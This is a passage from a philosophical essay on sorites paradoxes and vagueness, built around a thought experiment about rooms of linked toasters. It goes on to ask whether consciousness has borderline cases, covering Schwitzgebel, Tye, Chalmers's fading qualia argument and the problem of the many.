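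They found the opposite effect, called enhanced contrast. People gave up the first category early, so they tended to call a borderline square "blue" if they had started from green, and "green" if they had started from blue. The effect appeared when people chose between two colour names and when they answered yes or no to a single name. It did not appear when they matched colours without naming them, which suggests it comes from applying words and not from seeing the squares differently.

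If people judged the toaster rooms in the same way, someone going up the series might start saying "smart" at room 450, while someone going down might stop at room 550. Room 500 would be called "smart" on the way up and "not smart" on the way down, with the same 500 toasters and the same score, so the size of the room would not be enough to predict the verdict.

The result is hard to reconcile with the view that people actually follow the tolerance premise. Each square looks almost the same as the last, so tolerance should encourage people to keep the category they started with. Egré and colleagues explain the reversal by distinguishing two ways of applying a word. A borderline square is both green and blue in a tolerant sense, but neither in a strict sense.

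The experiment measures people's judgements, so it doesn't settle whether the borderline squares are blue. An epistemicist can explain the effect of order by saying that people make mistakes near a boundary they can't see, while a contextualist can say that both verdicts were correct in their own contexts.

Judgements may also vary by chance. Dzhafarov and Dzhafarov suggest treating the probability of an answer as depending on the room. Perhaps people call room 500 smart 50% of the time and room 501 smart 50.2% of the time. They compare this to a large, rusty balance. It seems absurd that one atom could tip it, but not that one atom could very slightly raise the chance of its tipping. Likewise, each toaster might slightly change how likely people are to call a room smart. These probabilities describe people's answers rather than degrees of truth, so an even split over room 500 would not make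 it half smart.

### No smart rooms at all

The remaining option is to accept all 999 premises and the conclusion. *Nihilists* about vague words hold that no room in the series is smart, so they reject the starting premise of the downward argument, that the full room is smart. Peter Unger defended this kind of view in "There Are No Ordinary Things", a 1979 paper that uses sorites arguments against the existence of things like tables and stones. Removing one atom from a stone always seems to leave a stone, but nothing is left once all the atoms are gone.

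An obvious objection is that the same argument applies to people, so nobody has ever been smart. A nihilist can reply that this changes less than it seems to. Room 1,000 still solves 1,000 problems and room 1 still solves one, and exact descriptions like these don't lead to a sorites argument. On this view, the word "smart" is defective, but all the facts that made it useful remain.

The downward argument looks just as good as the upward one, but accepting both would imply that every room is both smart and not smart. Unger and Samuel Wheeler, who defended a similar view in the same year, avoid this contradiction by accepting only the arguments that conclude that nothing is smart, bald or a heap. But they then need a reason to trust "one toaster is not smart" more than "some people are smart", and most people are about equally sure of both. Unless every other theory fails completely, it seems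 more reasonable to doubt the tolerance premise.

### The edges of the borderline zone

Dividing the rooms into three groups replaces one sharp line with two, and neither is easier to believe in than the original. Some logicians have done something similar by adding a third value, "indeterminate", to true and false. If the rooms up to 300 are clearly not smart, those from 301 to 700 are borderline, and the rest are clearly smart, then room 300 differs in status from room 301, although the two are almost identical.

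"Clearly smart" and "borderline" are also vague, so there are borderline cases of being borderline, which philosophers call *higher-order vagueness*. One can build a new sorites argument on the premise that one toaster never makes the difference between a clearly smart room and a borderline one. Adding more categories, such as "borderline clearly smart", creates more boundaries.

Supervaluationists face a version of this problem because they need a list of acceptable sharpenings, and "acceptable" is vague too. If a line at room 300 is acceptable and a line at room 299 isn't, they have a sharp boundary after all. If there is no fact about which sharpenings are acceptable, then for some statements it is unclear whether they are true on every acceptable sharpening. Degree theorists seem to need a first room that is smart to degree 1. In the simple formula above this was room 1,000, but any realistic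 assignment would make many of the larger rooms completely smart, and the smallest of these would be a sharp boundary.

Epistemicists have the easiest answer, since they already accept sharp boundaries that nobody can find. They can say that "clearly smart" means something like "knowably smart" and has its own hidden boundary. Suppose room 487 is the first smart room and knowledge requires a margin of ten toasters. People could then know that a room is smart no earlier than room 497, and could know that they know it no earlier than room 507. This answer will appeal only to people who can believe in the first hidden boundary.

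Michael Tye tries to avoid the problem by describing borderline cases in words that are themselves vague, so that his theory sets no exact point where they begin. Mark Sainsbury goes further, arguing that vague words have no boundaries at all. He compares belonging to a category with being attracted to a magnetic pole, not with being placed in a pigeonhole. The comparison fits the way people group objects around clear examples, and it gives a reason not to expect exact zones. But it doesn't by itself show which step of the toaster argument fails, so it falls short of solving the paradox.

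### Choosing a number

Someone who needs a definite answer can *stipulate* one. Suppose the owner of the rooms decides that, for a competition, a room is smart if it solves at least 750 of the 1,000 problems. Room 750 is then the first smart room. The number is exact because the owner chose it, just as somebody chose the 95% pass mark for the voting toasters. Under this definition, the premise "if room 749 is not smart, room 750 is not smart" is false, and ordinary logic is enough to show why.

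Dzhafarov and Dzhafarov discuss a similar case in which three people have to decide which numbers between 0 and 1 count as "close to 1". The group could set the boundary at three quarters, but it has no principle that favours that number over 3,001/4,000. Dzhafarov and Dzhafarov conclude that the choice is arbitrary but perfectly rational, because the group needs some boundary and the rules don't determine one. They also suggest that much of the paradox's appeal comes from people's discomfort with choices they can't justify.

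The choice between 750 and 751 is arbitrary, but some pass marks are still better than others. A pass mark of one problem would count a single toaster as smart, which it clearly isn't, and "smart" would lose most of its usual meaning. The right mark also depends on the test's purpose, so a competition meant to have only a few winners has reason to set a high one. These considerations can rule out many numbers without leaving exactly one.

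Stipulation also doesn't reveal the boundary of the ordinary word. A supervaluationist can see the owner as adopting one acceptable sharpening. For an epistemicist, the owner has introduced a new exact meaning, whose boundary will probably differ from the hidden boundary of the old one. A nihilist can welcome the new word as a replacement for a useless one. All three can agree on which rooms pass if the test is exact. If a judge has to decide whether an answer is "good enough", some of the vagueness returns.

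### No sharp line and no difference

The *continuum fallacy* is inferring that two things don't really differ because there is no sharp line between them. An example is arguing that a room of 1,000 toasters is no smarter than a single toaster because nobody can say which toaster makes the room smart. The room solves a thousand problems, compared with one for the single toaster. That difference is real whether or not there is a line between them, just as noon differs from midnight even though dusk has no exact beginning.

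This is a cruder mistake than the sorites argument, which reaches its conclusion by correct logic from 999 plausible premises. Nihilists don't have to make it, because Unger's argument is about whether a vague word applies to anything, and a nihilist can accept every difference in the rooms' scores.

A milder version of the fallacy is to conclude that people can't draw a line at all because they can't justify any particular one. Dzhafarov and Dzhafarov think this mistake helps make the sorites argument persuasive. They imagine having to send three different postcards to three people, with no instructions about who gets which. Nothing justifies one way of distributing the cards over another, but that is no reason not to send them.

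The large difference between room 1 and room 1,000 doesn't show that a sharp line separates the smart rooms from the others, because 999 small differences are enough to produce that difference. Epistemicists believe in such a line, but their argument for it relies on the principle that every statement is either true or false. Someone who rejects that principle for borderline cases can accept that the two rooms differ greatly without believing in an exact number.

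## Whether consciousness can have borderline cases

Well-informed people who hesitate over whether room 500 is smart already know its score. They only have to decide whether to use the word "smart", and the owner of the rooms can settle that by choosing a pass mark.

Experience seems different. Suppose that room 1,000 feels pain when its wires overheat and room 1 feels nothing. Someone who knows exactly what room 500 does could still wonder whether it feels pain. Choosing a cutoff for "in pain" would not settle this, because any pain the room feels was there before anyone chose the cutoff. It is also hard to believe that the answer depends on how English speakers use the word "pain", yet supervaluationists and epistemicists both start from how people use a word when they explain its vagueness.

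Many people conclude that each room either feels something or feels nothing, even if nobody can find out which. If so, a single toaster somewhere in the series makes the difference between feeling nothing and feeling pain. Such a boundary is harder to accept than an exact one for "smart", which would only separate two rooms with nearly the same score.

### Faint, vague and borderline experiences

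A system has *borderline consciousness* if no fact settles whether there is something it is like to be that system. This is different from having a faint experience. Someone who can barely hear a distant hum is still having an experience, and someone groggy after waking is confused but conscious.

An experience can also have vague content. In *Borderline consciousness*, Schwitzgebel (2023) gives the example of imagining a speckled hen without imagining any particular number of speckles. There may be no fact about how many speckles the imagined hen has, but there is definitely something it is like to imagine it. Similarly, someone with a name on the tip of their tongue may recall only that it is long and rare, but they are definitely having an experience.

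The philosopher David Papineau describes another kind of indeterminacy, which doesn't involve degrees. He thinks the word "conscious" may fail to single out one physical property. It could refer to a type of activity in neurons, or to a pattern of causes and effects that silicon chips could share. Papineau compares it to an Inuit word for whale oil when people began using a petroleum product that looked and worked the same. The word's earlier use didn't settle whether it applied to the new product.

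A room of toasters with the same organisation as a brain might be neither clearly conscious nor clearly not conscious. Adding toasters wouldn't settle the question, because the uncertainty is about the material and not the number. Schwitzgebel defends only borderline cases that lie on a continuum, like those between bald and not bald. He thinks "conscious" refers to one obvious property that pains, sights and conscious thoughts have in common.

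### Four possible answers

Schwitzgebel's argument for borderline consciousness starts from a list of four possible answers to the question of what is conscious. The last two rows of this table are based on the assumption that the smallest room has no experience and the largest does.

| Answer | What it implies about the toaster rooms |
|---|---|
| Nothing is conscious | No room has experiences, and neither do people |
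| Everything is conscious | Every room has experiences, even the room with one toaster |
| There is a sharp line | One toaster makes the difference between no experience and some |
| There are borderline cases | For some rooms, no fact settles whether they have experiences |

Exactly one of these four answers must be true. Schwitzgebel rejects the first three and so accepts the fourth, that consciousness has borderline cases. He addresses the argument to people who think that some biological or functional processes give rise to consciousness.

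Philosophers call the first answer *eliminativism*. Most eliminativists don't deny that people have headaches. They reject the philosophical concept of consciousness because they think it includes false assumptions, such as that experiences are immaterial or that people can't be wrong about them. Schwitzgebel replies that eliminativists will still want a word for whatever psychological property separates standard examples of conscious states from standard examples of unconscious ones. He calls anything with this property "quasi-conscious". Some systems have it and others don't, so eliminativists still have to say whether the line between them is sharp.

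The same choice remains after this reply, but it is easier to make. If being quasi-conscious is something like being able to report a state, it can have borderline cases as easily as being smart can, so eliminativists have little reason to resist them.

*Panpsychism* is the view that everything is conscious, including every electron. A panpsychist still has to say which combinations of electrons are conscious. If every combination of things is conscious, each toaster in a room of 11 takes part in 1,024 conscious systems, one for each collection it belongs to, including the collection that contains only itself. Schwitzgebel estimates that the number for each particle in a human body would be about 10^79 digits long. Most panpsychists would prefer to say that only some collections have experiences, but then, unlike those who accept every combination, they face the same choice between a sharp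 line and borderline cases.

### The case against a sharp line

Most scientific theories of consciousness tie it to something that comes in degrees. In global workspace theory, for example, information becomes conscious when it is available to many processes across the brain, such as memory, speech and planning. Information can be available to more or fewer of these processes, and for a longer or shorter time. Other theories tie consciousness to flexible learning or to the ability to represent one's own mental states, and animals have these abilities to different degrees. Schwitzgebel argues that none of these theories gives a reason to draw an exact line at any particular amount of availability or learning.

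A property can depend on something that comes in degrees and still have an exact boundary, as weighing at least a kilogram does. But a kilogram is an exact amount, and theories of consciousness contain nothing comparable. Someone who believes in a sharp boundary for consciousness therefore has to explain what in nature determines it, and Schwitzgebel considers two ways of doing this.

On what Schwitzgebel calls the *Perfectly Sharp Phase Transition View*, experience begins the way water freezes. A brain or a series of brains changes gradually until one more connection produces experience. Schwitzgebel's first response is that water doesn't freeze instantly, and at a small enough scale there are intermediate states. The same was true of the largest cluster in any real room of linked toasters. A transition with no intermediate states would have to be sharper than the brain processes that produce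 it.

He then presents a dilemma. When water freezes, many of its properties change together. It becomes hard, and a coin will rest on it. If consciousness began in this way, we would expect memory, attention, behaviour and brain activity to change abruptly together. Much does change quickly when a sleeper wakes, but people also have experiences while dreaming, so waking is not the boundary between having experiences and having none. When people fall asleep or go under anaesthesia, these don't always change abruptly together, and some people seem to be conscious under general anaesthesia. Researchers also haven't found a moment in a child's development, or a gap between animal species, at which all the signs of consciousness appear together.

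A defender could answer that experience begins abruptly while everything else changes slowly. Schwitzgebel objects that this would separate experience from the processes meant to explain it and from the evidence scientists use to detect it. Experience would also seem to have little effect on what people do, since it could appear in full with almost no change in their behaviour.

Schwitzgebel accepts that brains often pass quickly into consciousness, and rejects only the claim that there is never an intermediate state. A single gradual transition between no experience and definite experience would be enough to produce a borderline case. Evidence that single units can have large effects, such as the deletion of one weight from Llama-7B, is therefore only weak evidence against borderline cases.

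On the *Luminous Penny View*, the sharp line separates having no experience from having a tiny amount. Owning a penny is definitely different from owning no money, although a penny buys almost nothing. Similarly, someone's visual field might shrink to a single grey dot, which then disappears. Nobody would expect such a small change in experience to have obvious effects, so the lack of an abrupt change in behaviour is no longer a reason to doubt that there is a sharp line.

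Schwitzgebel objects that no animal seems to be a good candidate for having only the smallest possible amount of experience. A lizard has complex vision, so if it sees anything consciously, it presumably sees more than a grey dot. The same applies to ants and snails. The search for the simplest experience therefore moves to simpler and simpler systems, and Schwitzgebel notes that reasoning of this kind led Chalmers to the thermostat, which registers only whether a room is too cold. A view that attributes experience to systems that simple is close to panpsychism.

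This objection is weaker than the one about phase transitions. It assumes that a conscious animal's experience is about as rich as its senses, but Schwitzgebel himself gives examples of complicated processing without experience, such as the adjustments that keep a person balanced while walking. A lizard could process a detailed scene and experience almost none of it, which would be strange but can't be ruled out.

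Evolution gives another reason to doubt a sharp line. Mogensen points out that humans descend from single-celled organisms through billions of years of gradual change. If there is a sharp line between conscious and unconscious life, it probably falls between two almost identical generations of animals, and he does not find this credible.

Epistemicists won't find a sharp boundary for consciousness incredible, because they already accept hidden boundaries. Schwitzgebel suggests that they translate his question by asking whether "conscious" is like "green", whose exact boundary is hidden and usually unimportant, or like a description of an electron's lowest energy level, whose boundary is set by nature. If his arguments are right, "conscious" is like "green".

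### Why a borderline experience seems impossible

The main objection to borderline consciousness is that it seems inconceivable. We can imagine that a snail feels something or that it feels nothing. When we try to imagine something in between, we imagine either a very simple experience, which is still an experience, or no experience at all. Schwitzgebel writes that a "half-something is already a something," stating the difficulty as forcefully as his opponents do, although he believes in borderline cases.

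Michael Antony turned this into a detailed argument in *Are our concepts conscious state and conscious creature vague?* (2008). He proposed four conditions for conceiving of borderline cases in general and argued that "conscious state" fails some of them. As Schwitzgebel explains it, Antony thinks anyone who fully understands a vague word can imagine a series of small changes leading from clear cases, through borderline ones, to cases where the word clearly doesn't apply. For "bald", this could be a series of people with more and more hair.

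Antony argues that consciousness has no counterpart to the hairs whose number makes someone more or less bald. Felt qualities and points of view can't be the counterpart, because anything that has them is already conscious. Physical properties such as the amount of brain activity can't be either, because people can share the concept of consciousness while disagreeing about whether the mind is physical. So nothing in the concept itself implies that a brain with more activity is closer to being conscious.

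*Vagueness and Zombies* (Simon, 2017) starts from the claim that every borderline case has a description that can show any competent speaker why it is borderline. For example, a speaker who knows how much hair someone has, and where, can see why that person is borderline bald. Simon then appeals to *zombies*, imaginary beings that are physically identical to people but have no experiences. Many philosophers think we can conceive of zombies without contradiction. If so, even a complete physical description of a creature leaves open whether it is conscious, so no such description can show that the creature is a borderline case.

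In Simon's view, descriptions of experience also fail to show that a case is borderline. A description of falling asleep slowly, or of listening to a tone that fades until one can't tell whether one still hears it, is also consistent with a sharp cut-off that the sleeper or listener doesn't notice. If no description can show that a case is borderline, and every borderline case must have such a description, then there are no borderline cases.

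Philip Goff argued in 2013 that consciousness isn't vague. Having rejected borderline cases, he accepted panpsychism. Schwitzgebel explains that Goff's argument combines two views. One is that a word is vague because speakers haven't chosen among the more precise meanings it could have. The other is that attending to an experience reveals what being conscious is. The second view goes with property dualism, which holds that experiences are non-physical properties of physical things. If both views are right and "conscious" is vague, we should be able to discover its more precise meanings just by thinking about it. Apparently we can't, which suggests that the word isn't vague.

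### Whether the demand to imagine one is fair

Schwitzgebel replies that the demand to imagine a borderline experience is self-defeating. To imagine an experience from the inside is to imagine what it is like, but a borderline state isn't definitely like anything, so anyone who imagines what it is like has imagined something else. He compares this to searching for borderline bald people through a filter that shows only people who are definitely bald, a search that would fail however many borderline cases there were. A schoolchild might similarly refuse to believe in the square root of −1 because it can't be used to count things, yet mathematicians use the number without contradiction.

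A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of Michael Tye's work on the subject supports this reply with the philosopher Thomas Nagel's distinction between imagining a mental state from the inside and from the outside. Imagining it from the inside means putting oneself into a similar state. If the original state is only borderline conscious, faithfully imagining it would presumably produce a borderline conscious state too, so it wouldn't provide a clear example.

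The philosopher Geoffrey Hall also responded to Antony and Simon in "Is Consciousness Vague?" (2023). According to the review, he explored how vagueness in consciousness might make people's knowledge of it vague too, so that they could not definitely know about borderline cases. For example, if it is indeterminate whether a patient under anaesthetic felt the first cut, it may also be indeterminate whether the patient knew of any feeling. If knowledge works in this way, borderline experiences could be common without anyone being able to identify one by introspection.

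These replies explain why we would fail to imagine a borderline experience from the inside even if such experiences existed. The failure is therefore weak evidence against them, though as Schwitzgebel accepts, it isn't evidence for them either. His comparison with baldness is imperfect, because someone who removes the filter can look at a borderline bald man, while we have no similar way to inspect a borderline experience. Any example would have to come from an outside description of the system that has the experience.

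Schwitzgebel suggests what such a description might look like. Suppose scientists had established that global workspace theory is true, that a workspace of size X is definitely conscious, and that a workspace 1,000 units smaller definitely isn't. They could then study a workspace 360 units smaller than X, find out which animals have a workspace of that size, and gradually get used to thinking of it as borderline. Simon could answer that the description doesn't show that the case is borderline, since we can conceive of a zombie with the same workspace.

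Schwitzgebel answers that these arguments show at most that our concept of consciousness is incomplete. He compares it to the concepts of gold and life that people had in 1500. They could talk about gold without knowing what it was. They may have thought that lead shaded into gold by degrees and that living things were sharply divided from everything else, but the reverse turned out to be closer to the truth. Antony himself suggests that our concept of consciousness might change as the concept of life did, so he and Schwitzgebel may not disagree deeply.

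The dispute therefore depends largely on how much we can know about consciousness from experience alone. If attending to a pain reveals the whole nature of consciousness, our inability to conceive of a borderline case is good evidence that there are none. But if attending to a pain only lets us pick out a natural property whose nature we haven't discovered, that inability may be due to ignorance. Schwitzgebel adds that even someone who knows what a thing is may not know what its borderline cases are like. For example, a person can know that gold is the element with 79 protons but not know whether a nucleus in the middle of splitting counts as gold.

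Another objection, which doesn't depend on imagining anything from the inside, is that any two conscious states seem to be equally clear cases of consciousness. Baldness is different, because one bald man can have slightly more hair than another and so be closer to the borderline. Schwitzgebel replies that some other vague words are like "conscious" in this way. Cars, buses and bicycles are all plainly vehicles, and none seems closer to the borderline, but a piece of cardboard used as a sledge is a borderline vehicle.

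He doesn't insist on any particular example of borderline consciousness, but he suggests looking at animals of intermediate complexity, developing human foetuses, and people entering or leaving anaesthesia. Another possibility is an image that appears very briefly before a second image masks it. People usually see an image that lasts 200 milliseconds, and usually don't consciously see one that lasts 30 milliseconds. In between, they are often unsure whether there was an image. Their uncertainty could mean that they had borderline experiences, or that they definitely saw some of the images and not others but couldn't tell which.

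### A sharp ingredient in a vague whole

Schwitzgebel recalls in *Michael Tye on Vagueness about Consciousness* (2021) that Tye once defended the view that consciousness is vague. In his 2021 book, *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness*, Tye presents a paradox. If consciousness depends on physical states, it has to be vague, because those states come in degrees. But he argues that it can't be vague, because we can't conceive of a borderline case.

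Tye tries to resolve the paradox by distinguishing two kinds of consciousness. Every fundamental particle has a basic kind, which has no content and no borderline cases. The richer kind that people have arises when basic consciousness is transferred from particles to a brain state, which happens only if the state represents something and is ready to guide action and thought. A rock's particles have basic consciousness, but the rock doesn't, because it has no such states. Tye compares this to a play whose acts are all elegant, where the elegance of the whole depends on how the acts fit together. On this theory, a room of toasters would be conscious only if the toasters jointly formed representations that guided what the room did.

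The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that this doesn't remove the arbitrary line. Tye admits that it can be vague whether a state is ready to guide action. But if basic consciousness has no borderline cases, it must either reach such a state or not. Some borderline arrangements of particles would then receive it and others would not, for no apparent reason. Tye rejects ordinary physicalism because it would need such an arbitrary line, so it is hard to see why he can accept one in his own theory.

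Tye could avoid this by allowing the transfer to be vague. Schwitzgebel reads him as accepting that it can be indeterminate whether an animal has the right organisation, and so whether it is conscious. But then there are borderline conscious animals, and Tye has to explain why they are possible when we can't conceive of them. Making one ingredient sharp doesn't seem to help with either problem.

The reviewer also thinks Tye dismisses the vague option too quickly, and compares consciousness with life. In the nineteenth century, many people would have denied that anything could be borderline alive, because they thought living things contained a vital force, which a thing either had or lacked. People have since stopped believing in the vital force and accept viruses as borderline cases. The belief that consciousness has a sharp boundary might similarly rest on the idea that it is something extra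 and non-physical. Perkins argues in a dissertation that strong versions of dualism can't accommodate borderline consciousness, which would explain why dualists expect a sharp line. Tye answers that giving up the vital force was easy, but that giving up consciousness would mean nobody had ever felt anything. The reviewer replies that we only need to give up the assumption that consciousness involves something non-physical, not consciousness itself.

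### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

Another well-known series keeps the number and organisation of the units fixed and changes only what they are made of. Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, uses it to argue that any system with the same functional organisation as a conscious brain, at a fine enough level of detail, has exactly the same experiences. *Qualia* are the felt qualities of experience, such as the way red looks. His argument, which he presents as a case for what is most plausible and not as a proof, has seven steps:

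1. Suppose that a robot has the same functional organisation as a person watching a basketball game, but has silicon chips where the person has neurons, and that it has no experiences.
2. There could be a series of cases between the person and the robot, in which chips replace the neurons one at a time. Each chip responds to signals exactly as the old neuron did, so the organisation and the behaviour never change.
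3. The first case has vivid experiences and the last has none. Somewhere in between, experience must either disappear suddenly or fade gradually.
4. It is very unlikely to disappear suddenly, because replacing one neuron would then remove a whole field of rich experience. The known fundamental laws of nature contain no jumps of this kind.
5. If experience fades, someone in the middle of the series, whom Chalmers calls Joe, has only faint experiences. The bright red uniforms look pale pink to him and the roaring crowd sounds like a distant rumble. But Joe sincerely says that the uniforms are bright and the crowd is loud, because his organisation is the same as the original person's.
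6. It is very unlikely that a conscious, rational being whose mind is working normally could be so wrong about his own experiences.
7. So experience probably neither disappears nor fades, and the robot is conscious after all.

Chalmers supports step 6, the premise about the intermediate cases, by comparing Joe with people whose experiences really do fade. A person falling asleep also becomes less able to notice and describe things, but Joe's abilities are unchanged. Some blind people with brain damage insist that they can see, but their reasoning is impaired and Joe's isn't.

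The philosopher John Searle imagined a different outcome, in which the person realises that he is going blind but hears his own voice calmly describing a red object. Chalmers thinks we can rule this out. Unless beliefs can form independently of the brain, a new belief such as "I can't see anything" would require some change in how the brain works, and the replacements don't cause any.

Chalmers extends the argument from chips to a network of tiny people who do the work of the neurons, and toasters with suitable controllers would work equally well. If the argument succeeds, a room of toasters organised exactly like a brain has the same experiences as that brain. The argument doesn't show how few toasters would be enough for experience, because every system in the series has as many working units as the original brain.

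Chalmers denies that this is a sorites argument, because it doesn't rely on a tolerance premise. He allows that experience could fade through a series of small changes, but rejects this possibility for a separate reason. He is right about the form of the argument, but step 3 leaves out the possibility of borderline consciousness. Mogensen uses this gap to resist the conclusion.

Suppose consciousness is essentially a kind of brain activity, as water is essentially H2O. As chips replace neurons, it becomes less clear that the activity in the person's head still counts as brain activity. Joe is at a stage where no fact settles whether it does. On Mogensen's account, it is indeterminate whether Joe has the vivid experience of the game, and he definitely has no other experience. So Joe doesn't see pale pink, and he isn't a definitely conscious person who is wrong about what he experiences. Step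 6 can be true, but it doesn't apply to him.

Mogensen compares this to a bronze statue of Aristotle that admirers replace bit by bit with gold. At some stage it is indeterminate whether there is a bronze statue of Aristotle on the pedestal, but there is definitely no bronze statue of anyone else. If vagueness leaves some statements neither true nor false, it is also not true of any single replacement that the experience was present before it and absent afterwards, so in that sense the experience does not disappear suddenly.

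To make the reply work, Mogensen also assumes *holism*, the view that the parts of an experience are conscious only because they belong to a conscious whole. Without this assumption, if the first chips replaced all the neurons that carry visual information and only those, we might expect Joe to lose his visual experience and keep the rest. He would then be definitely conscious and badly mistaken, since he would still say that he could see. Under holism, if it is indeterminate whether the whole pattern counts as brain activity, it is also indeterminate whether Joe hears anything.

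Holism is controversial, although Chalmers accepts a version of it. Some opponents think that activity in the visual areas at the back of the brain can be conscious by itself. But the person might not be able to report that activity, so someone with a healthy brain could be wrong about their own experiences. Opponents who reason this way therefore have grounds for rejecting step 6, which gives them a different reason to doubt the fading qualia argument.

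Epistemicists can't use the first version of Mogensen's reply, because they think some particular neuron makes the difference between a brain and something else. He offers them an analogy with handwriting. If you write "Teru is wearing brightly colored yellow socks" again and again, pressing less hard each time, the writing becomes fainter until the pencil leaves no mark, but the socks it describes remain bright yellow as long as the sentence is readable. The brain activity that carries an experience might weaken in a similar way. The uniforms would look bright until one last replacement left nothing to carry the experience, which would then disappear suddenly. The analogy makes a sudden ending easier to understand, but it will satisfy only people who can already believe that one neuron settles whether something is a brain.

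Mogensen's replies let someone who thinks consciousness requires brain tissue keep that view without accepting that Joe is massively mistaken, but they don't show that the robot lacks experience. Anyone whom Antony or Simon has convinced that consciousness is sharp can't use the version that relies on indeterminacy. Mogensen points out, though, that what counts as brain activity is obviously vague, so assuming that consciousness is sharp comes close to assuming from the start that it isn't brain activity.

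In *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument* (2024), Schwitzgebel challenges step 6 more directly. Chalmers wants to persuade people who are undecided about whether the robot is conscious, so they can't yet trust its report that it sees bright red. Joe gives the same report for the same functional reasons. They could extend their trust in the original person along the series to Joe, or their doubts about the robot back to him, and nothing in the argument favours the first choice. If the chips in Joe's visual areas send normal signals but produce no experience, the part of his brain that reports on his experiences will receive the same signals as before, so we should expect it to make mistakes. Schwitzgebel also doubts that pale pink is a good picture of fading consciousness, because seeing pink is a different experience from seeing red, not less experience.

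He nevertheless agrees with Chalmers that the right organisation is probably enough for consciousness in other materials. He argues that if the universe contains many intelligent species made of different materials, and only one material can support consciousness, humans would have to be remarkably lucky to be made of it.

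## Which collection has the mind, and how many minds there are

Suppose a room of 1,000 linked toasters has a mind, and would still have one without any single toaster. The full room contains 1,000 collections of 999 toasters, one for each toaster left out. Each of these collections seems to have a mind, since it would have one if the remaining toaster were absent. Counting the whole room, that makes 1,001 candidates. If any 998 toasters are also enough, there are another 499,500, and if any 990 are enough, the total passes 10^23.

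This is not much of a problem for claims about capacities. If the room can add, so can each collection of 999, but they all produce the same answer on the same display, and someone who wants a sum has no reason to ask how many things produced it. But if the room has experiences such as pain, it seems to matter whether one thing is suffering or 1,001 things are.

### The problem of the many

Peter Unger raised the general puzzle in 1980. A cloud has no sharp edge, so millions of slightly different collections of droplets are equally good candidates for being the cloud. It seems to follow that there are either millions of clouds in that part of the sky or none. In 2004 Unger applied the puzzle to minds and used it against *materialism*, which here means the view that human beings are wholly material objects. He never set out the premises carefully. Segal, in *Materialism and Mental Manyism*,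 gives a version that runs roughly as follows:

1. If I am a material object, some collection of particles composes me.
2. If so, a great many other collections, each differing from mine by a few particles, also compose objects.
3. I am conscious, so all those objects are conscious too.
4. So if I am a material object, there are a great many conscious beings where I am.
5. There are not a great many conscious beings where I am.
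6. Therefore, I am not a material object.

Segal supports step 5 by describing the ethical consequences of denying it. If step 5 were false, someone who donated a kidney would impose the discomfort, and the small risk of death, on millions of others. A donor choosing between two equally needy recipients should also prefer the one with more surface area, because a larger surface has more candidates along it, so the operation would save more conscious beings.

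If we apply the argument to the toasters, we must conclude that the mind in the room isn't any collection of toasters. Many people would happily accept that, but they will find it harder to accept the same conclusion about brains. Unlike a cloud, the room has a sharp edge, and its rival candidates exist because it has more toasters than it needs. Cutter's example of a brain without one of its neurons is a rival of the same kind. A fuzzy edge would add more rivals. If 12 of the toasters had loose plugs, making it unclear whether they belonged to the network, there would be 4,096 ways to choose which of them to include.

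### Getting back to one mind

David Lewis proposed in 1993 that people ordinarily count things as one if they share almost all their parts. Two clouds that share all but one of their droplets are strictly two, but people describing the sky would say there is one cloud. Luke Roelofs extends this to ethics, and thinks the duty to help the larger number of sufferers applies only if sufferers who share almost all their parts count as one. Segal disagrees, and finds it overwhelmingly plausible, once somebody raises the question, that each conscious being should count separately.

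Who is right seems to depend on whether the 1,001 collections share a single pain or each have their own. If they share one, relieving it relieves only one pain, however many collections feel it, and Lewis's way of counting looks sensible. Segal points out that philosophers haven't settled this. On Jaegwon Kim's theory of states, for example, two things can never be in numerically the same state, so each collection would have its own pain.

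Another reply is that only the largest candidate qualifies, so a collection of toasters isn't a mind if it belongs to a bigger one. In the full room, this leaves all 1,000 toasters as the only mind. But this reply makes consciousness depend on a thing's surroundings. Suppose 999 toasters have a mind, and someone plugs in one more. The collection of 999 then stops being conscious, although hardly anything about it has changed. Ted Sider accepts this dependence. As Segal reads him, Sider also accepts a core property that doesn't depend on surroundings and that a single atom can't remove, which is that there is something it is like to be the thing. If each collection of 999 has that property, there are still 1,001 things with experiences, whatever we call them. The reply also needs an upper limit, because the toasters and a lamp in the corridor form an even larger collection.

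A supervaluationist can treat the mind in the room in the same way as the first smart room in the series. Every acceptable way of making the word "mind" precise picks out exactly one collection, but not always the same one. The room therefore has exactly one mind, although no particular collection is determinately that mind. Segal thinks this is an elegant treatment of clouds and trees, but he gives three reasons why it doesn't work for conscious beings.

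He first appeals to the view that consciousness has no borderline cases, which is disputed. He then argues that the reply works only if no sharpening counts two overlapping collections as conscious, and that nothing in the meaning of "conscious" requires this. The same is true of "blue", since a wall and the same wall minus a flake of paint can both be blue. Finally, he argues that when someone thinks "I am conscious", "I" refers to whoever is thinking, so there is nothing left to sharpen. That thinker is definitely conscious, and so is anything that differs from it only in ways that don't matter to consciousness.

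Segal argues that "I" is precise by imagining many overlapping bodies in one chair. God announces that he will destroy all of them except number 45. It seems to make sense for the person in the chair to hope to be number 45, but that hope would make little sense if "I" referred ambiguously to all the bodies. Some philosophers accept that "I" refers ambiguously because they think overlapping thinkers share their thoughts.

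The point about overlap seems the hardest to answer, because it doesn't depend on whether experience can be borderline. Segal allows that persons may, by definition, be unable to overlap. That definition would reduce the number of persons in the chair without reducing the number of things in pain.

Peter van Inwagen's solution is that a person is a single vague object, and some particles are neither definitely part of it nor definitely not. Segal replies that if the exact collections also exist, none of them is definitely distinct from the vague person. When two things aren't definitely distinct, one can't definitely have a property that the other definitely lacks. Since the person is definitely conscious, no exact collection definitely lacks consciousness, and if consciousness has no borderline cases, every one of them definitely has it. Van Inwagen denies that the exact collections compose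 anything. Segal answers that it still isn't definitely false that there are millions of conscious beings in the chair, and that for anyone deciding whether to give away a kidney, this is nearly as bad as if there definitely were. Both of Segal's replies assume that consciousness has no borderline cases, so they won't persuade anyone who accepts Schwitzgebel's argument that it does.

### When a collection is one system

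Toasters boxed in a warehouse don't form a system, but they may if they are linked. It is hard to say what makes the difference. Physical contact isn't necessary, because parts can work together by radio. According to *functionalism*, a mind is a pattern of causes and effects among parts, whatever the parts are made of, so a functionalist would look for the right pattern.

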